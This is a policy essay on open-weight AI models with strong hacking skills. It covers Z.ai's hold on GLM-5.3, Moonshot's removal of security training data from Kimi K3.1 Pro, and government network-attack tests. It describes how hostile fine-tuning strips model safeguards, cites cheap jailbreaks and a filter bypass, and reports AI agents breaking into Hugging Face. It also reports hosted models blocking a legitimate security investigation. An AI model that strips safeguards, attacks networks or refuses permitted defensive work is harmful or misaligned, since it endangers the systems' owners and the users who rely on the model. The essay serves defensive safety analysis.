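The institutes that tested Kimi K3 in July could not delay its release, so any precaution was up to the developer. Z.ai held back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks while selected security partners worked with it. Moonshot AI removed hacking material from the training of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. A delay gives other people time to prepare but doesn't change the model, while removing material changes what people can download. Both models were still far better at hacking than their predecessors.

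### The two-week hold on GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14. Z.ai built it from the same base model as GLM-5.2, and every improvement came from post-training, the later stages in which a developer turns a model that predicts text into one that carries out tasks. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a program rewards successful attempts.

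Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai deliberately trained the model to find software flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. Its skill at exploiting those flaws then grew more than Z.ai had intended. DeepLearning.AI, in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, puts this down to the model pursuing whatever rewards were available. Z.ai's own scores, from the *GLM-5.3* model card, show the difference:

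| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding and triggering known flaws) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench (building attacks on browser flaws) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym (attacks completed within six hours) | 39 | 130 | 293 |

GLM-5.3 was only slightly better than GLM-5.2 at finding flaws, but it completed more than three times as many ExploitGym attacks. Even so, it solved only 130 of the 869 tasks, or 15%.

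Z.ai said it would use the two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safety and security controls. It also presented the delay as a head start for defenders. Z.ai gave its partners access in controlled environments, and on the day of the announcement it opened a website about the more than 2,400 flaws its GLM models had found. Over 1,000 of these were critical or high in severity, and some were in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers.

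Z.ai held back the weights but probably did not block all use of the model. Axios describes access as limited to the partners, but DeepLearning.AI's article, written before the weights came out, lists GLM-5.3 as available through Z.ai's API and to coding subscribers from $18 a month. Z.ai could at least monitor those customers and cut them off. During the same period, it published the weights of a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, under a permissive licence, so anyone could download it. Flash has 320 billion weights, fewer than half as many as GLM-5.3, and was presumably weaker.

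It is hard to tell what the two-week hold achieved. The model card has scores on 16 capability tests, with detailed notes on how Z.ai ran them, but no refusal rates, jailbreak results or account of what the partners found. It also lists no changes to the model during the hold, so readers cannot tell whether Z.ai published a safer version than the one it had announced.

### What a delay can buy

During a hold, the developer can still retrain the model or cancel the release if testers find something alarming. To make use of the hold, the developer needs a test that the model could fail. Z.ai announced the length of its hold in advance, and Axios reports no finding that would have extended it.

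In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, Thinking Machines, which develops the Inkling models, argues for a different kind of delay, in which a developer releases a model in stages and widens access only when the evidence supports it. A model that is too risky to publish today may become acceptable as defences around it improve. On this view, the length of a hold should depend on the evidence, and could be months or indefinite.

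Two weeks also adds little to the warning defenders already get. In July, AISI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months at hacking, and an extra two weeks lengthens that gap by about 7% to 12%. Two weeks may be enough for a maintainer to fix a flaw that Z.ai reports on the first day, but many hospitals and small companies take much longer to install updates.

For those organisations, a short hold could make things worse, because each published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. On ExploitBench, which gives models the same advantage, GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2. A hold that produces hundreds of fixes protects people who update promptly, but anyone who hasn't updated when the weights are released faces attackers with a more capable model and hundreds of published fixes to work from. This is a reason to hold the weights longer,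 not to leave the flaws alone, since someone else would probably find them.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded three days after the announcement by warning that open-weight models with hacking skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with Z.ai, and OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face a few weeks earlier. But a two-week delay does not address his concern, and Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used GLM-5.3 once the weights were public.

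### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23 and published its weights on November 4. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, including reinforcement learning in hundreds of subject areas.

As this training grew, Moonshot noticed that the model was steadily improving at finding and exploiting software flaws, although nobody had set out to teach it to do so. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced the skill to security material in the general mid-training data and to a set of security exercises among the reinforcement learning tasks. Mid-training is a stage after pretraining in which a model learns from more carefully chosen text. Moonshot removed the security material and exercises but kept the ordinary programming material.

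The developer then compared the released model with a version trained the same way but without the removal, which few developers have done. It ran both on an internal test called xdev-bench-hard. *Модель Kimi K3.1 Pro научилась ломать Linux без спроса* (Antipov, 2026) describes the test, whose tasks reproduce real flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel and the mail server Exim. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It must write an attack that runs code of its choice in an isolated environment, then retrieve a hidden string to prove the attack worked. It has three attempts and no strict limit on time or answer length.

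Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, also gives Moonshot's scores for Kimi K3 and for a rival open model from DeepSeek:

| Model | Tasks solved | Tasks failed |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 14.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% | 19.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 66.7% |

The removal doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19% of tasks. But the extra training had raised the score by 57.2 points over Kimi K3, and the removal reversed only 9.5 points of that gain, about a sixth.

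Percentages can understate a change near the top of a scale, so the odds of success are also useful. Without the removal, the model solved about 9.5 tasks for each one it failed. The released model solved about 4.3, and Kimi K3 solved one for every two it failed. The removal cut the odds by more than half, but the released model's odds were still more than eight times Kimi K3's.

An attacker could also make up some of the difference with extra attempts. If all the tasks were equally hard and attempts were independent, the released model would succeed in about 43% of single attempts, against 54% for the version without the removal. Given five attempts at each task instead of three, the released model would solve about 94% of them, more than the other version solved in three. This is the best case for the attacker, because real tasks vary in difficulty and some may be beyond the model however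 often it tries. But someone working on a private copy of a program can usually make a few more attempts.

The effect of the removal is also less certain than it looks from two scores with decimal places, because the test may have been small. The published accounts do not give the number of tasks, but all four scores fit a test of 21 tasks, with 19, 18, 17 and 7 solved. A test with 42 or 63 tasks could give the same percentages. If there were only 21, the model solved two fewer tasks after the removal, and two equally skilled versions could easily differ by that much through luck. The ten-task improvement over Kimi K3 would be much harder to explain by luck.

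Antipov warns that a score of 81% does not mean the model can break into eight out of ten programs. Kimi K3's results support this. It solved a third of Moonshot's tasks, each of which required it to run its own code, but NIST, CAISI's parent agency, reported that it could not run its own code using any of ExploitBench's 41 browser flaws. Moonshot's test therefore seems considerably easier, perhaps because of the hints or because browsers are better protected.

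### Moonshot's reasons for stopping there

Moonshot tried to limit the model's hacking skill rather than remove it altogether. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company aimed to avoid open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The company says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been publicly available for at least three months. It also argues that organisations can use such a model to check their own software, including old systems that rarely get a security review.

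This is a marginal-risk argument with the best closed models as the baseline, so the limit rises as they improve. The standard also counts a skill that closed models offer behind filters as already available to everyone. Moonshot's choice of comparison matters because the removal changed how K3.1 Pro compared with other open models. By the company's own figures, K3.1 Pro would have been clearly ahead of DeepSeek's model without the removal, but ended up slightly behind.

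Moonshot may also have had a legal reason. A week before the announcement, China proposed banning the export of AI technology that generates malicious software and restricting tools that use AI to find flaws. The draft was still open for comment, and AsiaOne does not report that it influenced Moonshot. But a company planning to release its model worldwide would have had good reason to show it was taking care.

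### What nobody has reported testing, and what AISI found

The most useful missing figure is the amount of retraining needed to bring the released model back to 90.5%. Antipov wrote in October that nobody yet knew how hard this would be and that Moonshot had offered no independent evidence that the removal would last. Maier reviews the company's account of its hacking tests and mentions no attempt at hostile retraining.

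Moonshot was unusually well placed to test whether an attacker could recover what it had removed from the model. It had the removed material, which an attacker would need to find or recreate, and a version of the model to use as a benchmark for full recovery. OpenAI had already shown how to run such a test in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks*, its study of gpt-oss.

An outside test did follow the release. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) appeared on December 8, 34 days after the weights. The institute had set both models loose on three new simulated company networks. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, gives the results:

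| Simulated network | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life: the attacker starts inside and must complete 23 steps | 3 of 10 attempts completed, 20 steps on average | 2 of 10 completed, 19 steps on average |
| Doing Life Advanced: the attacker starts outside, without a password | 1 of 10 completed | None completed, 21 steps at best |
| Zero Energy: no known way in | None of 12 completed | None of 12 completed |

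The US government barred foreign users from Claude Mythos 5 on June 12. Less than five months later, anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which did about as well as Mythos 5 in these three networks. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, even though AISI used it as Moonshot offered it, without a jailbreak or retraining. To test Mythos 5, AISI had to have the model's safeguards switched off.

Each successful run by Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42. If failed runs cost the same, an attacker would pay about $140 per success in the first network and $420 in the second.

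Like the network that Kimi K3 attacked in July, these networks had no active defenders, and AISI had planted a route through the first two. The models made too few attempts for AISI to rule out modest differences between them. Neither model got through the remaining network, which had no planted route, though OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra models did so in every completed run.

AISI did not test the models' ability to develop exploits, so its results neither confirm nor contradict Moonshot's 81%. It also had no access to the version of K3.1 Pro with the security material left in. Removing that material might have made the model worse at attacking networks, or it might have made no difference, since a long attack depends heavily on planning and on recovering from mistakes. The results do show that K3.1 Pro could attack a small company's network by itself despite the removal.

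### Removing knowledge and training refusal

Even a modest removal may be harder to undo than refusal training. Refusal training leaves the dangerous facts in the weights, so an attacker only has to teach the model to comply. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues report that attackers could consistently undo earlier safeguards within several hundred fine-tuning steps.

If a model never learned the facts about a dangerous subject, an attacker has to supply them by finding or writing accurate texts and training the model on enough of them. Someone who could assemble those texts would already know a good deal about the subject, so the people who most need the model's help are the least able to assemble them.

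### The Deep Ignorance experiment

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested how well this works for biology. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. Some models learned from all of it, and others from what remained after the researchers removed texts related to biological threats.

Their filter had two stages. A program first passed any document with fewer than two terms from a list of specialised vocabulary, about 92% of the pretraining documents. A small AI classifier could then read the rest and decide which were about dangerous biology. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list had caught, between 8% and 9% of the total, including a lot of harmless science.

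The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of scientific text about biological threats, in up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood this more than ten times as well as models with the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on harmless text also quickly undid one of those safeguards, but it didn't restore the knowledge the filtered models lacked.

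The researchers found no loss of unrelated skills in tests of common sense, reading comprehension, and general knowledge in 53 subjects outside biology. They caution that removing so much text could affect a model in ways these tests miss.

The 10,000-step attack took about 17 hours on two NVIDIA H200 chips, or roughly $100 at an assumed $3 per chip per hour, so resisting it is less impressive than it sounds. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can manage 100 steps can probably manage many more. They expect the main obstacle to be getting good data. The collection they used, together with its test questions, cost more than $200,000 to make, and its contents were fairly harmless. A collection of dangerous texts would be harder to put together, though nobody has measured how much harder, or how well a model would learn from a poor one.

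Filtering failed when the prompt contained the missing information. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. When the prompt included the relevant summary, the filtered models answered about as readily as the unfiltered ones. A second safeguard, circuit breaking, prevented this by disrupting the model's internal processing of a chosen subject. But no combination of safeguards stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

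This failure is less serious than it appears, because someone who already has the right paper can read it without a model's help. It is more serious if the model can search for papers itself and explain them to people who would not understand them on their own.

The models were small, and the researchers tested their knowledge with multiple-choice questions about related but harmless biology. A model the size of Kimi K3 might infer some missing facts from the rest of what it knows. A more determined attacker might also do better, so the results are a minimum for what hostile retraining can achieve.

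### Why hacking is harder to filter out

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge that appears in only a small share of documents. It has worked less well against general tendencies such as producing abusive text, which a model can learn from almost any kind of text. Hacking falls somewhere between the two. Some techniques for defeating a browser's defences are as specialised as virology. But much of the work is reading code, understanding how a program uses memory and noticing where it goes wrong, which a good programmer also does when fixing an ordinary bug. After Moonshot removed the security material it had identified, the model still solved 81% of the tasks.

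Moonshot's removal was also narrower than the one in *Deep Ignorance*. It covered mid-training and reinforcement learning, but neither Maier nor Antipov describes any filtering of the pretraining text that Kimi K3 had already learned from. A developer that filtered all three stages might achieve more but would also make the model less useful to defenders.

Z.ai more than doubled GLM-5.3's ExploitBench score through practice alone, without changing the base model. This worked because a computer can check immediately whether an attack has succeeded, so a model can try thousands of times and learn from its successes. Biology has no equivalent, because checking each answer would require a laboratory experiment. Someone might therefore be able to restore a model's hacking skill without the removed texts, using old software with known flaws, which is easy to find, a program to check the results,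 and a good deal of computing power. They would also need practice environments, but these are getting easier to build, and Z.ai used AI agents to build many of its own.

In hacking, the missing information is also often in the prompt. An attacker who wants to break into an open-source program can give the model all of the program's code, as Moonshot did in its test. Filtering cannot remove knowledge of a program that the model first reads during the attack.

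Filtering therefore protects better against biological weapons than against hacking, although it could still slow down an attacker with little skill or computing power. Moonshot's scores also show how much a published model can improve. Kimi K3 solved a third of the tasks, and within about three months of its launch, Moonshot had raised that to 90.5% with further training. Few outsiders could afford that much training today. But Kimi K3's weights have been public since July, and what Moonshot removed from its successor does not prevent others from training those weights in the same way.

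## What a test that does not rely on access control would require

Moonshot AI removed hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training but did not report how easily someone could train the skill back in. This omission would matter less for a hosted model, because access control would still offer some protection. Testers must judge an open-weight model without that protection. Current practice offers limited help, because much of it assumes that the developer controls access.

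### How developers count access control as safety

Casper and colleagues cite safety documents in which Google, Anthropic and OpenAI describe combining safety training with content classifiers and enforcement of their usage policies. They conclude that none of these measures gives reliable assurance for an open-weight model.

Developers relied more on access controls in 2026 as their models got better at hacking. Anthropic used them to offer Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 only to selected defenders. OpenAI began limiting its models' hacking abilities to vetted defenders, according to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills*. OpenAI asks potential clients to apply for "trusted partner" status, as Fox Business' *OpenAI co-founder warns AI models are becoming harder to control* reports. Both companies judged a model acceptable for some users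 and too dangerous for others, a distinction they could not enforce if they published the weights.

### Three factors in the risk of misuse

A simple formula shows how much difference access control can make. For one person who wants to misuse a model:

expected harm = chance of getting access × chance that the safeguards fail × harm the model makes possible

The numbers below are invented. They describe the same model, first as a hosted service and then as a download:

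| | Hosted | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the misuser gets access | 30% | 95% |
| Chance that the safeguards fail | 5% | 95% |
| Harm the model makes possible | $10 million | $10 million |
| Expected harm | $150,000 | about $9 million |

Publishing the weights multiplies the expected harm by 60, although the model's abilities stay the same. The access figure is slightly below 100% because some people can't get the necessary hardware. The safeguards fail almost every time because a misuser who can't remove them can download a copy from which someone else has removed them. The forum post *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* adds that many open-weight developers include few safeguards.

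The hosted figures assume that the host screens users and repairs its safeguards. A 5% failure rate could describe a filter that fails completely for 18 days a year, until the host repairs it. Anthropic took about that long to block the bypass in Fable 5. A careless host might admit 90% of misusers and have safeguards that fail 90% of the time. The expected harm would then be $8.1 million, nearly as much as for published weights. FAR.AI's estimate that a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 would cost $58 suggests that such hosts exist. A hosted model should therefore get credit only for protections that have withstood serious attacks.

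Multiplying the factors can also understate the expected harm from a hosted model, because people who can get past an identity check are probably better than average at getting past a filter. If the safeguards fail 20% of the time against them, the hosted model's expected harm rises to $600,000, and publishing the weights multiplies that by 15 instead of 60. An average also doesn't distinguish many small frauds from one catastrophe, so a developer should work out the figures separately for each kind of harm.

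When the first two factors are close to one, the result depends almost entirely on what the model can do and what it costs to run. Cost is a weak protection. In AISI's tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro broke into a simulated company network for about $140 per success, which would not deter a criminal hoping for a ransom of thousands of dollars. The largest models cost more to run, but a developer should not count on today's prices lasting.

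### Testing altered versions, before release

Someone misusing an open-weight model can choose which version to run, so testers need to measure the most dangerous version that a capable person could make. AISI calls worst-case testing after hostile fine-tuning "a crucial step" for open-weight releases.

Fine-tuning is only one way to alter a model. Casper and colleagues also list deleting some of the weights, merging several models, storing the weights with less precision, and changing the model's internal signals while it runs. Researchers have concentrated on fine-tuning, which itself has many variants because an attacker can choose different data, training methods and settings. A safeguard that resists one variant can fail against another. Testing them all would be too expensive, and nobody yet knows which few would be enough. Testers can therefore prove that a particular altered model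 is dangerous, but they can't rule out danger in the versions they haven't tried.

Few developers have reported even an imperfect test. In October 2025, Casper and colleagues read the documentation for the most-downloaded language model of that year from each of ten organisations. Only OpenAI reported testing a tampered version of its model, gpt-oss. Six organisations mentioned removing harmful training data, but none mentioned training the model to resist tampering, releasing it in stages or tracing its descendants. Some developers may have done this work without publishing it.

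Testers must also finish before the weights are public, while the developer can still retrain the model or cancel the release. AISI wants audits to inform the decision to release, but government testers got full access to GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 only when everyone else did. The developer should test the exact version it intends to publish, since further training would make the results out of date. It should not promise a release date that leaves no time to deal with a bad result.

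The developer can learn more by first offering the model as a hosted service that customers can fine-tune. Hosts normally try to block harmful training data, but Casper and colleagues point out that a developer preparing an open release would usually want to allow such data, because the developer needs to see how people might misuse the weights. However, the most capable misusers may wait until they can download the weights.

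### Leaving a margin for better tools and training

A published model will still be available when people have better training methods and software for running it. If a developer publishes a model just below its limit for dangerous capability, someone is therefore likely to push the model over that limit. Casper and colleagues call such hidden potential a "capability overhang". They note that a little fine-tuning and longer reasoning have raised some models well above their advertised abilities, but that researchers understand this effect poorly in open-weight models.

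Z.ai's models show how large the margin might need to be. Two months after publishing GLM-5.2, Z.ai announced that further training had raised the ExploitBench score from 24.4% to 54.4% in GLM-5.3. If a regulator had set the limit at 50%, GLM-5.2 would have passed, even though further training could take the same base model past the limit. Allowing for a 30-point gain would have lowered the highest acceptable score to 20%, and GLM-5.2 would have failed.

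Thirty points may be too much to allow, because Z.ai has skilled staff, its own training environments and far more computing power than most criminals. But two months is a short time in the life of a published model. A government institute could get a better estimate by measuring how much current tools and training improve open-weight models from a year earlier. It would have to repeat the measurement often, since the past year's progress may not predict the next year's well.

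### Crediting only safeguards that survive tampering

Developers shouldn't get credit for a safeguard that disappears after an hour of retraining, and other people should test safeguards too. Researchers often report that their own defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples, but Casper and colleagues found that the same kinds of defence fail much sooner when other researchers attack them. AISI says that a few dozen examples and a few minutes can undo current defences.

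Even thousands of training steps can be cheap to run, so it would be more useful to express a safeguard's strength as the total cost of removing it, including finding suitable data and hiring someone with the skill. The developer should then compare that cost with the model's total value to all potential misusers, since only one of them has to pay it. Without a common measure, developers have an incentive to add superficial safeguards that do well on easy tests.

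Removing dangerous material from the training data has the best record so far, and AISI ranks it among its two most important measures. But Casper and colleagues note that while filtering succeeded in small experimental models, it seems to have had little effect in gpt-oss. A developer therefore needs to test its own filtered model rather than rely on results from someone else's.

The tests should also let the model search the web, which may supply the information the filter removed. Human experts search for information in their own subject more effectively than novices do, so a model that knows little biology might also search for it badly. Casper and colleagues knew of no test of this in large models. One would be worth running because it would help show how much protection filtering gives in practice.

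### Outside testers and fixed thresholds

Developers have an interest in passing their own tests. Outside testers can correct for this only if they have the weights, because someone who can only send requests to the model can't see what a retrained version would do. AISI's other top priority is therefore full-access audits, in which outsiders can examine and alter the model.

Companies often resist sharing weights because they fear theft. That objection is weaker when a company plans to publish the same files a month later, although a leak would still be serious if the auditors then found the model too dangerous to release. The auditors would also need time to collect data, train several hostile versions and test each one, which would presumably take longer than the 22 days CAISI spent on GLM-5.2 without retraining it.

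After a release, anyone can do this work, but some researchers face legal risks. According to Casper and colleagues, some major open-weight developers do not consistently promise to leave good-faith safety researchers alone, and some create legal or technical obstacles for them.

Someone also has to decide in advance which results would stop a release. Otherwise, a developer facing a launch date can find reasons to accept a bad score. Özcan and colleagues want government safety institutes to set the thresholds, because companies currently make inconsistent decisions. In 2025, Anthropic warned that its hosted Claude Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's updated R1, which was free to download, scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks that July. Those benchmarks don't measure weapons knowledge, so R1 may have been less dangerous, but there was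 no common test for comparing the two models' risks.

Experts disagree about where to set the limits. Özcan and colleagues compare two 2025 reports on AI and biological weapons. The US National Academies of Sciences focused on specialised biological design tools and found that these could not yet create a pandemic pathogen on their own. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, looked at general language models and warned that they were quickly approaching expert level. Both institutions concluded that misuse still required considerable expertise, but the National Academies' findings could support watching and waiting, while RAND's could support acting soon.

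Biologists, weapons inspectors and power grid operators would need to help write such thresholds. Özcan and colleagues also suggest that safety institutes work with intelligence agencies, which know more about real attackers, and publish guidance without the secret details. Developers and outside researchers would still need to see the thresholds, even if some test questions stayed secret.

### Tracing a model's descendants

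Testers will miss things, so someone should watch what happens to a model after its release. If investigators can link a malicious program to a particular open-weight model, defenders can study that model and prepare for similar attacks. Hidden marks can help trace a model, but ordinary changes to the model can make them undetectable. Casper and colleagues describe several other methods. Researchers can compare two sets of weights to judge whether one came from the other. A developer might also use cryptography to prove how it trained a model, for example that it did not use a particular set of data, but such proofs need far too much computation for large models.

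Comparing weights works better for simple descendants than for models merged from several parents or trained on another model's answers without using its weights. Casper and colleagues estimate that mapping all of Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons. It would be more practical for safety institutes to list, say, the 20 most dangerous open-weight models and for Hugging Face to compare each new upload with those.

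AISI likens these methods to fingerprinting, which helps the police even though a careful criminal can wear gloves. It thinks the main obstacle is getting model-sharing sites to adopt the methods. But tracing covers only models that someone uploads or investigators seize. Özcan and colleagues therefore also want national teams that collect reports of AI-assisted attacks, and regular exercises in which hospitals, power companies and biosecurity agencies rehearse their response.

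### How the main proposals differ

AISI's guidance lists options for developers. Its researchers rate how useful each option is, including not publishing a dangerous model, and provide a checklist for developers to describe what they did. They don't specify what result should stop a release. Casper and colleagues describe 16 unsolved technical problems, four of which concern testing altered models, and leave most policy questions aside.

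Özcan and colleagues come closest to proposing a rule. Under their tiered plan, developers would publish most models openly but offer a model above a safety threshold only to approved researchers. Those researchers might download it, as scientists do with medical records from the UK Biobank, or use it in a closed environment without receiving the weights. If no tier were safe, the developer would not release the model.

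Files in the download tier could leak, as those of Meta's first LLaMA did. A closed environment avoids this risk because the host keeps the weights, but it limits what researchers can do with the model. Casper and colleagues discuss technical compromises, such as splitting a model between the user's computer and the developer's. Another is to encrypt the weights so that they work only with requests the developer has processed, but existing systems can handle only tens of millions of weights, a tiny fraction of the number in Kimi K3.

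The fourth proposal came from a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, where more than 100 participants from 13 countries discussed priorities for AI safety research. The contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei and several Chinese research institutes. They agreed that developers should test for the worst misuse, including hostile retraining, before publishing a model, and they called for practical thresholds and better tracing. They put more weight on preparing society for attacks than the other proposals did, because prevention can't be relied on once weights are public. They recommended research rather than policy, so the agreement binds nobody, but it shows that researchers from competing companies and countries can agree on what to test.

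None of the four specifies how large a safety margin should be, and there is no established method for setting one. Methods for making safeguards last and for tracing altered models exist but are unreliable. Worst-case testing works well enough to find some dangers but can't rule out others. Finishing the tests before release and giving outsiders the weights are much easier, since they require only time, money and the developer's consent.

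### Whether open weights help defenders more

The shutdown of Fable 5 and the arrival of Kimi K3 turned these technical questions into a public dispute. In July 2026, the US government was considering action against Chinese open-weight models. Microsoft responded by organising an industry letter, published as NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). According to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), the letter had 25 signatories on July 24 and 235 by August 2.

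Google and OpenAI signed later, leaving Anthropic as the most prominent company outside the campaign, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Days earlier, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described OpenAI and Anthropic as allies on the subject.

The signatories concede that published weights are "beyond the original developer's control". They argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of similar ability, and that a few closed models would be single points of failure. They also want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". If this means only harms that have already happened, the requirement conflicts with testing before release, because the developer can't withdraw the model once those harms appear. If harms demonstrated in a laboratory also count, the requirement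 is compatible with testing before release.

Hugging Face's experience is the best evidence for the signatories' argument about defence. When it investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, it first tried hosted models, which blocked its work because they could not distinguish an investigation from an attack (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026). Hugging Face complained that the attacker "was bound by no usage policy" while its own investigators were. It finished the work with a copy of GLM-5.2 on its own machines (TechNode, 2026). The agents came from a closed-model company, so the case also supports the letter's warning that closed models can fail.

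It is less clear that defenders benefit more overall. Hosts could have solved Hugging Face's problem by approving trusted security teams in advance, as OpenAI now offers to do, though a company already under attack can't wait for approval. Analysing an attack is also different from building one. CAISI found GLM-5.2 well behind the best American models at exploiting browser flaws, yet it was good enough for this investigation. Open-weight models might therefore still be useful to defenders even if their most dangerous attack skills were limited.

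Attackers benefit too. Fortune (2026) reports that the security company Sysdig documented what it called the first fully autonomous ransomware attack that same month. A small hospital may have neither the skilled engineers nor the many computers that Hugging Face has.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered the letter in a published statement. He denied that the company had ever sought a ban on open weights and called models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not stop criminals, because they rarely operate as legitimate American businesses. He instead wants mandatory tests of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, for hacking, biological and alignment risks before release.

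Amodei doubts that wide access always favours defenders, and his strongest example is biology. A model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years even in the best case. This is a good reason to judge each kind of danger separately. Defenders can use a hacking model to find and fix flaws in their own software, but few hospitals could use a biology model to protect their patients in time.

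Greg Brockman of OpenAI has also warned about the hacking capabilities of open-weight models. He wants defenders to use much more computing power than attackers, perhaps ten times as much. That could work for large software companies. OpenAI would also profit from it, and Fox Business notes that the company used the Hugging Face break-in to promote its security models.

Others want to encourage safer open weights. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, published in October 2026, proposes giving leading American developers the antitrust protection they want so that they can work together against security threats and the copying of their models. In return, they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

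The proposal puts the test before the release, but a fixed schedule could put pressure on evaluators to approve a model on time. A company that earns its money from hosted models, on the other hand, could be happy for its open model to fail. The evaluators would therefore need to be independent of both the company and the officials waiting for the release. Hedlin instead suggests that the government promise tens of billions of dollars for American open-weight models that meet set criteria for performance and safety, and pay only on delivery. That would give developers a reason to pass a demanding test.

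### One standard for open and closed models

Amodei's call to test open and closed models alike could mean several things, some of which would favour one kind of model over the other. If testers examined every model as its developer supplied it, they would favour open weights, because they would count refusals as safeguards even though users can remove them. If they ignored all safeguards and set one limit on raw capability, they would treat hosted models unfairly, because Anthropic and OpenAI might have to withdraw their best models even if their filters and account checks worked.

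A common limit on the remaining risk is fairer because each developer would get credit for the protections that would actually be in place against misuse of its model. Using the invented figures from earlier, suppose a regulator accepted $500,000 of expected harm per misuser. The limit would allow a hosted model that makes up to about $33 million of harm possible, but an open-weight model could make only about $554,000 possible. Developers could therefore publish the weights only of models much less capable than those they could host.

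Such a standard would not affect most open-weight models, especially if it exempted less capable ones, as Amodei suggests, but it would probably block some of the best. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to selected organisations because of its hacking skills, and Kimi K3.1 Pro later did about as well in three simulated networks. If a regulator decided that those skills were too dangerous without access control, Moonshot could not have published K3.1 Pro. Results from three networks without defenders are weak evidence for such a decision, but better tests could easily give the same result.

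A neutral rule could therefore amount to a ban on open release of the most capable models. Özcan and colleagues accept this possibility and recognise that it could leave most of the world without access to those models. The ban need not be permanent, because a developer could publish a similar model later if it found safeguards that lasted, or if defenders had fixed enough of the weaknesses that the model could exploit.

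Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source web software Drupal, would set a higher bar for intervention. In *Responsibility follows control*, he proposes that a government block a release only with clear evidence that the model makes catastrophic harm much easier than existing closed models and other tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger instead of moving the release to another country. He thinks rules for the companies that build products on a model can usually do more, because those companies decide what the model can access and do.

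That works well for mistakes by legitimate businesses, but a criminal who runs a model privately builds his own product and sets his own rules. Buytaert's comparison with closed models overlooks their safeguards, as Moonshot's standard for Kimi K3.1 Pro does. His second condition is harder to answer. If the United States blocked an American model while a Chinese company published an equally capable one, American users would lose a tool, but criminals would lose very little. Amodei agrees that testing would have to be global, and hopes that China would cooperate at least on biological weapons.

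Large companies could also shape the rules to suit themselves. David Sacks and other critics warn that extra scrutiny of open weights could become regulatory capture, protecting closed-model companies from competition. Testing costs could have the same effect, since a university can't easily pay for a study like OpenAI's. Public institutes could reduce this problem by testing small developers' models for free and publishing their thresholds. They would also have to hold hosted models to the same limit. If a regulator blocked Kimi K3.1 Pro but ignored a hosted model that could be jailbroken for $58, it would be protecting closed-model companies as Sacks warns.
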